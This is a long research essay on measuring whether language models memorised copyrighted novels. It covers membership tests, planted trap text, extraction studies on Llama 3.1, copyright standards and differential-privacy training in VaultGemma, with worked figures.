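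| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.540 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.545 |

The last column shows a model that never trained on any of the passages, so its AUCs differ from 0.5 only because some groups of passages were easier to predict than others. Given these differences, the 0.539 for a single copy is almost no evidence that the test can detect the passages, but the 0.996 for 64 copies is conclusive. Bordt and Pawelczyk likewise found that standard membership tests gave no meaningful signal on ordinary text with few repetitions. A test that used the model without insertions as a reference would probably have done better on passages with few copies, as it did with OLMo 2.

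With the same passages and number of copies, the Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than those trained on 100 billion on nearly every measure. If only the relative frequency mattered, 64 copies in 500 billion tokens would correspond to about 1,900 in the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B. But larger models memorise more, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 50 times as many parameters as the larger Hubble model, so far fewer copies could be enough to produce the same memorisation.

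In an extra set of 1-billion-parameter models, passages inserted only during the first quarter of training were not detectably memorised by the end. Passages inserted only in the last quarter were memorised more strongly than passages spread over the whole run.

The smaller models did not memorise passages from popular books noticeably better than passages from obscure ones, and the larger models gave the popular passages only a slightly higher likelihood. The team had removed copies of the passages from the web text, so this suggests that models memorise famous books better mostly because there are more copies of them.

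### Planting a mark in a novel

None of this helps with a book that is already published. Wei, Wang and Jia accept that the owner must prepare the text before release. A new edition could carry a mark, but the test would detect only the use of that edition.

Developers also routinely remove repeated text, which could delete the traps. Meeus and colleagues reply that most of this *deduplication* compares whole documents and would not remove sentences repeated within a book. They add that searching for repeated sentences takes a lot of computation and can make a model worse at some tasks. If a developer did remove repeated sentences, an author could vary each copy slightly, since Shilov and colleagues found that inexact copies also add to memorisation. The strangest traps work best but are presumably also the easiest to spot, and Meeus and colleagues concede that a developer who knew about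 traps and wanted to remove them probably could.

A novelist would find it harder to hide traps from readers than to get them past developers. Meeus and colleagues hid a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that a standard web crawler collected it, but they acknowledge that traps may be impractical for book authors. An e-book file could hide text similarly, but a scan of the printed pages would not include it.

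*LexiMark* (2025) avoids visible nonsense by replacing selected words with less predictable synonyms, which keeps nearly all of the meaning. To get a p-value, the author has to choose between the words at random. Suppose the novelist finds 20 places where either of two words would suit her, and flips a coin for each. If the company never used her book, the model will give the word she used the higher probability half the time on average, even if it always rates the more elegant word as more likely. The chance that her word gets the higher probability in 15 or more of the 20 places is then about 2%. Choosing at random removes the flaw in Nik Khah's comparison, where the author had picked the better word. The Hubble team ran a version of this experiment, inserting one of two paraphrases of the same sentence, chosen at random. The models began to give the inserted paraphrase the higher probability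 after as few as four copies. The novelist should choose sentences that reviewers are unlikely to quote.

All these tests need the model's token probabilities, which companies often withhold. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) avoids this by planting invented facts in ordinary prose and asking the finished assistant questions about them. Novels are already full of invented facts, so a novelist could draw a minor character's birthplace at random from a list of 1,000 villages and later ask the assistant where the character was born.

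A positive result from any of these methods shows that the planted text, or a copy of it, reached the training data, but not that the model memorised the prose around it. Traps are designed to be easier to memorise than a normal page. Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that even small changes in how a canary is presented can change the result, so they warn against extending canary measurements to other training records without further tests. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because in CroissantLLM a trap that appeared ten times in a book the developers certainly used was almost indistinguishable from one that was not in the training data.

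## Llama 3.1 and The Da Vinci Code: a later book in place of a second model

An author can plant a random sentence only in a text that she hasn't published yet. If her novel is already in print, a later novel of hers may replace the unused sentences as the comparison. Suppose she publishes a sequel after the company has finished collecting its training data. The model never trained on the sequel, so the model's scores on it measure how well it predicts her prose, characters and lighthouse without having stored the text. If passages from the first novel score far higher than anything in the sequel, her style and subject are unlikely to be the reason.

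This comparison runs the same model on two books, so it avoids the training that a leave-one-out comparison needs to produce a second model. The result therefore depends on how similar the books are, rather than how similar the models are. BookMIA also used later books as non-members, but they had different authors from the member books, and a simple word count was enough to separate the two groups.

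### Scoring a whole book, passage by passage

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) developed the measurement in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 200 books from Books3 on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. For each passage of 100 tokens, they gave the model the first 50 and calculated the likelihood that it would produce the other 50. At each step the model may choose only among its 40 most likely tokens, as in many real systems, so a passage scores zero if any of its last 50 tokens falls outside that set. The calculation takes one pass through the model and no sampling. The team counted a passage as extracted if its likelihood reached 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. Even at 90% per token, the likelihood of all 50 is only 0.5%.

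To cover a whole book, they moved this window forward ten characters at a time, giving about 27,000 overlapping windows for *The Great Gatsby*. A book's *coverage* at a given threshold is the share of its characters that fall in the second half of at least one window scoring above that threshold. The table compares the first Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the case against Meta. All three models trained on Books3, which contains both books.

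| Model | Harry Potter, threshold 1% | Harry Potter, threshold 50% | *Sandman Slim*, threshold 1% | *Sandman Slim*, threshold 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B reached the 0.1% threshold on only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but memorisation varied widely between books. The model had memorised nearly all of Harry Potter and of George Orwell's *1984*. Given the words "Mr. and Mrs. D", it wrote out a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page Harry Potter book. The researchers only had to supply a new chapter heading whenever it stopped.

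Most of the 200 books looked more like *Sandman Slim*. Coverage also depends on how much of the book the tester supplies. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the team gave Llama 3.1 70B 800 tokens of the preceding text instead of 50.

To check that the 0.1% threshold was not too low, the team ran the same procedure on novels published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. In one of them, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, only one window in about 62,000 reached a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. The threshold was therefore about 13 orders of magnitude higher than that book required, and the study almost certainly undercounted memorisation.

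### Setting the threshold from unseen text

A year later, in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues used unseen text to set the threshold itself. When the question concerns a large population of texts, they use a *conformal test*, which ranks a candidate passage against N control passages that the model never trained on. Its p-value is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

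This is the rank calculation for planted sentences, with the candidate included in the count. If the candidate was not in the training data, and it resembles the controls in every way that affects the score, it is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 passages. The chance that its p-value is 1% or lower is then at most 1%. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, a candidate has to score above the fifth-highest control, and its p-value cannot be lower than 1 in 5,001.

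A published passage, unlike a planted sentence, was not drawn at random, so anyone running the conformal test has to argue that the controls match.

The team ran the test on OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 controls from articles dated 2024, after that data ends. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue with its most likely token at every step.

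| Length of the continuation | Members reproduced exactly | False-positive rate that the controls certify |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The 0.04% comes from a single control that the model reproduced, and that control turned out to contain older text.

The longer continuations are much rarer but much better evidence, and scoring passages by probability shows this more clearly. To hold the false-positive rate (FPR) at 0.1%, the team needed a probability threshold of 0.95 for ten tokens but only 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ for fifty. The share of members above the threshold exceeded the FPR by 1.06 percentage points for ten tokens and 2.64 points for fifty. Even the fifty-token test therefore flags fewer than 3% of the Wikipedia passages that the model certainly trained on.

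Controls that contain old text make the test stricter. The team found 12 such controls among the 5,000. Removing them raised the excess for fifty tokens from 0.44 to 3.06 points at the lowest false positive rate that could be certified with the controls.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticises a study that reported models reproducing up to 85–90% of some books after further training. That figure counts every run of five matching words, anywhere in the book. The researchers had prompted the models with detailed summaries of each excerpt and collected about a hundred times as much text as the book contains. They didn't run the same procedure on a control book that the models had never seen, so nobody knows how much of the 85–90% comes from common phrases and from wording in the summaries. Cooper accepts the study's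 longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine, and published the criticism because would-be plaintiffs wanted to cite the study.

### Four books and their successors

An author with one novel has no population to sample from. For this case, Cooper and colleagues paired each of four books from Books3 with a later book by the same author, published after Llama 3.1's training data ended in December 2023. They scored every window of both books with Llama 3.1 70B, then set the threshold for the earlier book at the later book's highest score, rounded up to the next power of ten.

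| Author | Book in the training data | Later book | Threshold | Coverage of the earlier book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Brown | *The Da Vinci Code* (2003) | *The Secret of Secrets* (2025) | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| Suzanne Collins | *The Hunger Games* (2008) | *Sunrise on the Reaping* (2025) | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| Ta-Nehisi Coates | *We Were Eight Years in Power* (2017) | *The Message* (2024) | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
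| Joseph Finder | *Killer Instinct* (2006) | *The Oligarch's Daughter* (2025) | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none |

The most predictable 50-token passage in an unseen thriller has a probability of 10⁻²¹. That is −0.97 nats per token, or a geometric mean probability of 38% per token. The kitchen paragraph, at about 10⁻¹¹ under the company's model, would have exceeded that probability by ten orders of magnitude.

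Coverage fell slowly as the threshold rose. When each threshold was made 100,000 times higher, coverage was still 55.6% for *The Da Vinci Code*, 46.4% for *The Hunger Games* and 28.4% for Coates's book. *Killer Instinct* had one window above its threshold, and apart from that window the scores of Finder's two books were indistinguishable.

### Memorised, but out of reach

Nobody could get most of this text out of the model by asking for it. If a passage has probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe. The kitchen paragraph would need about 200 billion attempts for the same chance.

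Cooper and colleagues took 100,000 attempts as a realistic limit. Within that limit, a user could obtain passages covering 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ. More than four-fifths of the coverage found by the comparison with *The Secret of Secrets* therefore could not be obtained by sampling within the limit. The team proposes to call text *extractably memorised* only if it both scores higher than the unseen text and can be obtained in a realistic number of attempts.

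A user can get past this limit by not sampling at random. A search that tracks several of the most likely continuations at once recovered 17.1% of the novel nearly word for word, using about as much computation per passage as 20 samples. This included 2.3% of the book that would not have appeared in 100,000 random attempts.

The extraction tests in *Kadrey v. Meta* could therefore show only the minimum amount that Llama had memorised. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that researchers have extracted long stretches of books from commercial systems as well as open models.

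### What one later book can rule out

Comparison with a single later book does not guarantee any error rate. Cooper and colleagues say this explicitly and describe the threshold as a measured maximum. The tens of thousands of windows in the later book don't help, because neighbouring windows share most of their text and all of them come from one book. If we count books instead of windows, N is 1, and the smallest p-value the conformal formula can give is one half. If the novelist had written two equally predictable novels and the company had trained on neither, the best passage in the first would still score higher than the best passage in the second about half the time.

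One window above the threshold, as in *Killer Instinct*, is therefore no evidence of memorisation, but two-thirds of a novel above it is. The passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that a user could obtain within 100,000 attempts each have a probability of at least 3 × 10⁻⁵. They cover an eighth of the book, and each scores more than 10¹⁶ times higher than the best passage in *The Secret of Secrets*. It's hard to think of a difference between two Dan Brown thrillers, other than training, that would produce this gap. But that is a judgement based on the gap's size, and there is no formula for converting it into a probability.

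An author who needed an error rate could measure coverage for 99 unseen novels as she did for her own, and claim memorisation only if hers had the highest. Scoring 99 novels takes far less computation than training 99 models. But most of the novels would be by other authors, and the false positive rate would be 1% only if her novel, had the company never used it, would have been as likely as any of the others to have the highest coverage.

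Differences in publication date, which made BookMIA unreliable, could also distort this comparison. A model might find a 2003 thriller easier to predict than a 2025 one because it has read more about the world of 2003. Finder's two books are 19 years apart, and the older one had no visible advantage. This is only one pair, but it suggests that age alone does not push passages above a threshold set in this way. Using two books from the same series, as Brown's and Collins's pairs do, also helps with the objection that a model knows a series such as Harry Potter from the rest of the web, because the model will know the recurring characters when it scores the newer book too.

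Zhang, Das and colleagues would still object that nobody has measured how often a model trained without *The Da Vinci Code* would score it this highly. They do accept long word-for-word reproduction as evidence, which covers part of the result. Their objection is stronger for passages just above 10⁻²¹, where a different training run might have changed which book scored higher.

Later books also contain some older text. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had certainly seen, and it quotes *The Hunger Games* itself. Keeping such lines would have set the threshold far too high. The team therefore used Claude to search the web for the sources of the later books' highest-scoring passages, and a person checked every passage before removing it. Each removal can only lower the threshold and raise the reported coverage, so an opposing expert would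 want to review the removed passages.

The team did not remove quotations from the earlier books, and some of the books' coverage comes from those quotations. In the 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues had tested *We Were Eight Years in Power* on Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 and Llama 3.1 both gave high probabilities to four short stretches of the book, including lines from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Those stretches are a small part of the book, but they count towards its coverage even though Coates did not write them.

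The same problem affects an author's own words when other people quote them. Seven of the largest models in the 2025 study, from four developers, had all memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*, and both contain lines that many websites repeat. A high score shows that the model trained on the passage or something very close to it, but not which document the passage came from. Quotations could explain why models memorised two famous passages, but they could hardly explain two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*. Full pirated copies on ordinary websites could. Proving that a company used a particular pirate library therefore takes other evidence, such as the company's records.

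A low score proves even less. Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct* and Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* were both in Books3, which Meta used to train Llama, yet the two writers would have learned almost nothing from this test.

### Can models complete text they never saw?

Two groups of researchers, led by Ken Ziyu Liu and John Morris, argued in 2025 that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation, because language models can complete real text word for word even when it was not in their training data. If this were common for long passages of prose, a high score for the kitchen paragraph would be much weaker evidence that the model had memorised it.

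Cooper and colleagues reply first that neither group removed near-copies of training text from the passages they treated as unseen. These near-copies included famous material such as quotations from the US Constitution. A model trained on hundreds of slightly different copies of a sentence has, in effect, trained on the sentence. Second, they argue that a claim of memorisation should always be relative to a baseline. If unseen passages of the same kind also get high scores, the threshold rises and the test doesn't support a claim of memorisation.

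The second reply is stronger, and simple experiments support it. When the team asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat a given text, it reproduced 70.1% of the Wikipedia passages it had trained on and 70.6% of those it hadn't. A matched comparison correctly shows no evidence of memorisation here, without any special rule against such prompts.

The first reply partly depends on what the novelist wants to know. Suppose the company removed her book but kept a fan site with most of its text slightly altered, and the model then completed the kitchen paragraph exactly. By Cooper and colleagues' definition, the paragraph was in the training data because a near-copy was. That answer makes sense if she is asking whether the model holds her writing. If she is asking whether the company used her file, Liu's and Morris's warning still applies, and the completion is weaker evidence than it seems.

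### When a model counts as a copy

For US copyright law, the important question may be how easily users can extract the book's text from the model. Lemley and Cooper point out that US courts have not yet decided whether a model's weights can themselves be a copy of a book. (Lemley has represented defendants in several of the AI cases, including *Kadrey*.) If the weights are a copy, then making the model and each download of it infringe copyright unless an exception such as fair use applies, even if no user ever asks for the text.

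The US copyright statute doesn't settle whether a model that can reproduce a work is a copy of it. It defines a copy as a material object from which a work "can be perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated". A compressed music file qualifies although nobody can read it directly, but it gives the same result every time. A model may produce a passage only once in a thousand attempts, and Lemley and Cooper find no US precedent that fits. They expect courts to take a functional approach, finding a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract. They call this result unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current law.

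Cooper and Grimmelmann start from the same words but set a lower bar. They require the probability of a near-exact copy to be high enough to rule out coincidence. The word "can" in the statute might cover even a small probability, but they set this threshold because a model can have a non-zero probability of producing any output of a given size, including any copyrighted work.

Coverage of *The Da Vinci Code* would be close to the 68.5% that beats the unseen book under the coincidence standard, but at most 12.3% under the functional standard. Even 12.3% overstates what is straightforward to extract, because the user must already have the 50 tokens before each passage and may need 100,000 attempts to get the next 50. The first Harry Potter book would count as a copy inside Llama 3.1 70B under either standard. Cooper and colleagues concluded in the 2025 study that memorisation varies so much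 between books that class actions are a poor fit for claims about it, since what is true of one author's book may be false of another's.

Two European courts have ruled on whether a model contains a copy. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court found on 11 November 2025 that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics that had appeared in ChatGPT's answers. GEMA is the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. According to Lemley and Cooper, the decision is under appeal. An English court reached the opposite conclusion about photographs and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

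Coincidence is harder to rule out for lyrics than for novels. Lyrics are short, and choruses repeat, so a model that has produced a chorus once can copy it the second time without having memorised anything. The Wikipedia results show how often ten matching tokens occur by chance. An expert could run the matched comparison on songs that the same writers released after the model's training data ended, and score only the first appearance of each line.

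## VaultGemma: training so that no single sequence matters

All the comparisons so far are made after a model has been trained. A developer can also train a model in a way that keeps any one item from changing it much. Nobody then needs to build a second model without that item, because it would behave almost exactly like the first. Google did this with VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters released in September 2025. It was then the largest open model trained from the start with differential privacy (DP).

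### Clipping, noise and accounting

In ordinary training, the developer takes a batch of text sequences and works out a *gradient* for each one, which is the list of small changes to the weights that would make the model predict that sequence better. The training software averages the gradients, adjusts the weights and moves on to the next batch. *DP-SGD*, the standard method for private training, changes this routine. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, describe a version that works like this:

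1. Draw a batch at random, giving every sequence the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Calculate each sequence's gradient separately and *clip* it. If the gradient is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to the total for every weight. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σC.
4. Divide by the batch size and adjust the weights.
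5. Calculate the ε and δ of the whole run from σ, the batch size, the number of steps and the size of the dataset.

Suppose C is 1, the page with the kitchen paragraph has a gradient of length 20, and a page of stock phrases has one of length 0.5. Clipping shortens the first gradient to 1 and leaves the second unchanged. However strange the novelist's page is, its contribution to the update has the same limit as any other page's, and the noise hides a contribution of that size.

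Step 5 is necessary because every training step reveals a little about its batch, and the small amounts add up. The total grows slowly because each sequence is used in few training steps and an observer does not know which ones.

VaultGemma's settings show how the noise hides one sequence but not the general patterns of language. According to the technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), Google trained the model on the 13 trillion tokens it had used for an earlier model, Gemma 2, cut into about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each, so a typical sequence took part in about four steps and could push the weights by about 4C in total in any one direction. With σ at 0.614, the noise in that direction adds up to about 194C over the run. A pattern shared by hundreds of thousands of sequences pushes the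 weights the same way in every batch, so its total effect easily exceeds the noise.

### What the guarantee covers

This training guarantees ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence. As in the earlier example with ε = 2, a membership test with a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1% can detect at most 7.4% of the training sequences.

For the kitchen paragraph, the guarantee is stronger than that figure suggests. If training without the novelist's page would practically never produce a model that gives the paragraph more than −1 nat per token, then training with the page produces one with a probability of at most δ, about one in nine billion. This bound requires no second training run, but it assumes that the paragraph lies inside one sequence and appears nowhere else in the data.

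Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in the blog post *VaultGemma* that, as a result, the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally supply a fact that appears in many.

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues at Google also tested for memorisation directly. They took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and compared its output with the next 50. VaultGemma reproduced none of them, even when up to 10% of the tokens were allowed to differ. The Gemma models trained without DP all reproduced some. The test was fairly easy to pass, since ordinary models seldom recite a sequence they saw only once. The mathematical guarantee is better evidence, because it limits how well any test can detect a single sequence, including tests that compare likelihoods.

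### The loss of quality

The table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easier school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

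Sinha and McKenna describe VaultGemma's quality as on a par with that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 has a newer design than VaultGemma, so DP probably explains only part of the difference in quality between the two.

Part of the loss comes from model size. Step 3 adds noise to every weight, so a larger model receives more total noise. McKenna and colleagues trained models with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters and found that the best size for a fixed amount of computation is typically at least ten times smaller with DP than without it. The saved computation goes into much larger batches, which dilute the noise. They also found that extra computation can bring almost no improvement unless the developer also has more data or accepts a larger ε.

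The largest gap in the table is in general knowledge. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) examined this gap in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They asked models to write encyclopedia articles, split the results into single claims and used another model to check each claim against the corresponding Wikipedia article. On 231 science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model with twice the parameters that trained on the same mixture of data. GPT-2 reached 39.1%, although all of the Wikipedia articles were written after its training data ended.

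When the DP models had failed to learn a fact, they wrote something false instead of leaving it out. Ramesh and colleagues think this is partly because noise flattens a model's predictions, moving probability from the right word to wrong ones.

They also tested how often a fact must appear before a model trained with DP learns it. They invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional place, and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 epochs. With ε at 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times per epoch. That result does not carry over directly to VaultGemma, which has a smaller ε but has learned some facts. Its very large batches matter as much as ε. But both experiments show that DP limits the learning of information that nobody has a right to keep private.

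Clipping and noise apply to a book's facts and ideas exactly as they do to its sentences. For copyright, this is a defect, and Elkin-Koren and colleagues criticised near access-freeness for the same one.

In *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025) propose a weaker guarantee that would avoid some of this. It limits the chance that somebody can reconstruct a listed secret, but does not hide whether the secret was in the data. Each secret can have its own level of protection. In their experiments, the noise was about one-eighth of that needed to run DP-SGD on the whole dataset, and the loss on unseen text was about 7.5% lower. For a novel, the method could protect the wording and leave the plot unprotected. However, their proposal is for a company training on its own files, where the owner of the secrets also gains from a better model. They also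 acknowledge that deciding what counts as a secret, and finding every document that contains it, may be the hardest part.

### A novel is 127 sequences

The novelist's book has 130,000 tokens and fills 127 sequences, and VaultGemma's guarantee covers one at a time. A rule called *group privacy* extends a guarantee from one item to several. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, use it for people who contribute many records. If a procedure satisfies DP with ε and δ for one item, then for k items it satisfies DP with

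ε_k = kε and δ_k = δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

With ε = 2, the limits on a membership test become useless very quickly.

| Text | Sequences | ε for the whole text | Most members a test could catch at a 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page or two | 1 | 2 | 7.4% |
| A long blog post | 2 | 4 | 54.6% |
| A short story of 2,300 words | 3 | 6 | 99.8% |
| The novel | 127 | 254 | 100% |

At ε = 254, training with the novel may be up to 10¹¹⁰ times more likely to produce a model in some given set than training without it, which is no practical restriction. The formula stops guaranteeing anything even sooner, because δ exceeds 1 by the thirteenth sequence, a chapter or two into the book.

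Group privacy is a crude rule, and Chua and colleagues point out that tighter calculations exist for DP-SGD. These would give a figure far below 254, but the guarantee would still be too weak to protect the novel. The calculations must allow for an observer who knows all the other data and sees the weights after every step, and for the worst case in which all 127 sequences push the model in the same direction. Together the sequences take part in about 520 steps, so their total push could reach 520C against accumulated noise of 194C. By measuring only along that direction, the observer could detect the novel in over 60% of the cases where it was in the training data, at an FPR of 1%. Real chapters would push in many different directions, so the actual trace is likely to be much fainter, but nobody can guarantee that.

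Copies cause the same problem for shorter texts. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues state that their guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. Google's sampling could include one document up to seven times, although most sources had fewer than three repeats. Under group privacy, a page used seven times has an ε of 14, not counting pirated copies or reviews that quote it.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on about 15,000 passages of 100 tokens that each appear at least five times in the Pile. They gave the model the first half of each passage.

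| Model | Passages completed exactly |
|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% |

DP therefore cut verbatim completion by about 30% on much-repeated text, after an earlier test on ordinary text had found no verbatim completion. Diwan and colleagues do not know which passages were in Google's data, and had no comparable model that never saw them, so some of the 7.6% may be predictable text. But some of it certainly isn't, because in one case VaultGemma completed a hash, which no model could guess. These completions don't break the guarantee, which never covered text with many copies.

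### Making the book or the author the unit

The obvious remedy is to make the whole book the privacy unit. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating private synthetic data, notes that most papers on private synthetic text don't discuss the unit, and that how developers pack text into training examples largely determines it. For copyright, Chen and colleagues ask whether the unit should be a chapter, one volume of Harry Potter or the whole series. They expect the answer to change over time and want methods that can adapt.

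Chua and colleagues compared two ways of protecting everything that one person contributes. The first keeps at most k records per person and adds enough noise to protect any group of k records. The second samples people instead of records for each batch, then averages the gradients from each person's records and clips the average. The second gave slightly better results in most settings, especially at small ε.

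One of their experiments used the book as the unit, although the text was human-written summaries of the books. They trained GPT-2 further on the summaries and measured *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Data and privacy unit | Without DP | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book summaries, by book | 24.1 | 27.0 | 27.4 |
| Company emails, by sender | 18.6 | 29.9 | 34.0 |

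DP raises the loss on the summaries by about 0.11 nats per token at ε = 8, and the benefit of training on those summaries may not have been much larger. Moving from ε = 1 to ε = 8 barely helped, which suggests that the model learned little from the books at either setting. There were only about 180 books, and DP needs many units to hide the contribution of any one.

That requirement makes book-level training difficult for a large model too. McKenna and colleagues stress that the data budget in their calculations is the number of contributors, not the number of training examples. If VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens consisted entirely of novels as long as this one, the number of units would fall from 12.7 billion to 100 million. In a real collection, most works are short web pages, so the number would fall much less. Long works would then lose the most influence, because clipping by work allows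 a novel no more influence on each step than a recipe. Making the author the unit would go further, limiting someone with forty novels to the same maximum influence as someone with one blog post.

A text can also belong to several people. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email in which Alice wishes Bob a good recovery from surgery. If only the sender counts as its owner, Bob's medical information is unprotected. A review that quotes three novels has the same problem. The paper's method links each training example to everyone it concerns, and guarantees that the model would be nearly the same if all the text linked to any one person had been completely different.

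To achieve this, the developer has to discard examples until no person is linked to more than k of them. Keeping as many examples as possible under that rule is an NP-hard problem, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Ganesh and colleagues found that a simple greedy method did nearly as well as more elaborate ones. It favours examples linked to few people, so an essay quoting thirty novelists would be among the first discarded. Their method also assumes that the links are already known. This is reasonable for emails, which list their senders and recipients, but web pages don't list the novels they borrow from.

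### A theorem about careful users

Cohen assumes this tracing problem away in order to ask what DP would then achieve. His answer concerns a person who uses the model to write something and does not want to copy anybody by accident. The theorem has three ingredients:

- The training procedure satisfies DP with parameters ε and δ.
- The dataset is *golden*, meaning that at most one item in it stems from any copyrighted work. It may include the *Abbey Road* album cover or one parody of it, but not both.
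- The user is *β-blameless*. Take any one work and train the model on data scrubbed of everything that stems from it. With that model, the user would produce something substantially similar to the missing work with a probability of at most β.

The proof is short. For any work c, the full dataset and the scrubbed one differ by at most one item, so DP applies. The chance that the user copies c with the real model is at most e^ε times the chance with the scrubbed model, plus δ, which makes at most e^ε·β + δ. If the dataset gives access to N copyrighted works, adding up the risks for all of them, and a final β for works that the dataset doesn't touch, gives a total risk κ of at most

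κ = (e^ε·N + 1)·β + N·δ

Unlike near access-freeness, this bound holds however many prompts the user tries.

Cohen illustrates the bound with ε = 5 and N = 200,000. He suggests that someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 10% risk of copying, while Stephen King might accept one in a billion. The paper gives the necessary β as about 10⁻⁶ for the toast and 10⁻¹⁵ for King, but the formula gives stricter values. For the toast, e^ε·N is about 29.7 million, so β must be about 0.1 divided by 29.7 million, or 3.4 × 10⁻⁹. The table assumes that δ is zero.

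| Writer | Works at risk (N) | Accepted risk (κ) | Necessary β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding toast | 200,000 | 10% | 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Stephen King | 200,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Wedding toast, similar ideas in only 100 works | 100 | 10% | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

The correction matters because Cohen conjectures that a conscientious person could achieve a β of about 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. If Cohen is right, the toast's author could comfortably meet the printed figure, but would have to be nearly as careful as he thinks possible to meet the recalculated one. Even then, the guarantee would allow a one-in-ten chance of copying.

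The last row shows a solution that Cohen suggests, which is to count only works with similar ideas. This makes N much smaller. Adding up the risks over every work is very pessimistic, since a realistic picture of a bird will never resemble the Cat in the Hat. δ sets a separate limit. Even with VaultGemma's tiny δ, N·δ is 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ for 200,000 works, which is far above the risk that King would accept.

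VaultGemma does not meet the theorem's conditions for books. Its items are sequences, so even a single copy of the novel adds 127 items from one work to the data. Cohen considers golden data hopeless for training a large model from scratch, but feasible, if expensive, for tens of thousands of items. That is enough to fine-tune an existing model. A publisher could license such a collection and vouch for it, but the guarantee would cover only the fine-tuning, not what the model had learned before.

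Nobody can check whether a user is blameless, including the user. Cohen's reason for thinking people could manage to be blameless is mostly conviction: "I can't shake the belief that I could do it." Under his proposal for who should pay, nobody would need to check this. The provider would compensate the copyright owner if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, which experts could establish by searching the data. For an author, that would be much easier to prove than anything about the model's likelihoods.

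### Access as a game

In *The Access–Similarity Lens*, Saha, Huang and colleagues apply the same mathematics to the lawsuit by turning the legal question of access into a game. The defendant flips a coin to decide whether to train on its full dataset or to leave out every document that shares protected expression with the novel. The plaintiff gets the model, the novel and the rest of the data, and has to say whether those documents were left out.

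This is the novelist's original question. She starts with less information than in ordinary membership inference, because she does not know which documents in the collection contain her words. Saha and colleagues prove that if DP training covers groups of n documents, and at most n documents share expression with her novel, the usual DP limit on membership tests also applies to her test.

In a second game, the plaintiff tries to reconstruct the work from the model. DP again limits her chance of success to e^ε times her chance of guessing the work without the model, plus δ. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that DP does more than either game requires, because it protects every document in the collection, copyrighted or not. They expect that someone could find a method that loses less quality.

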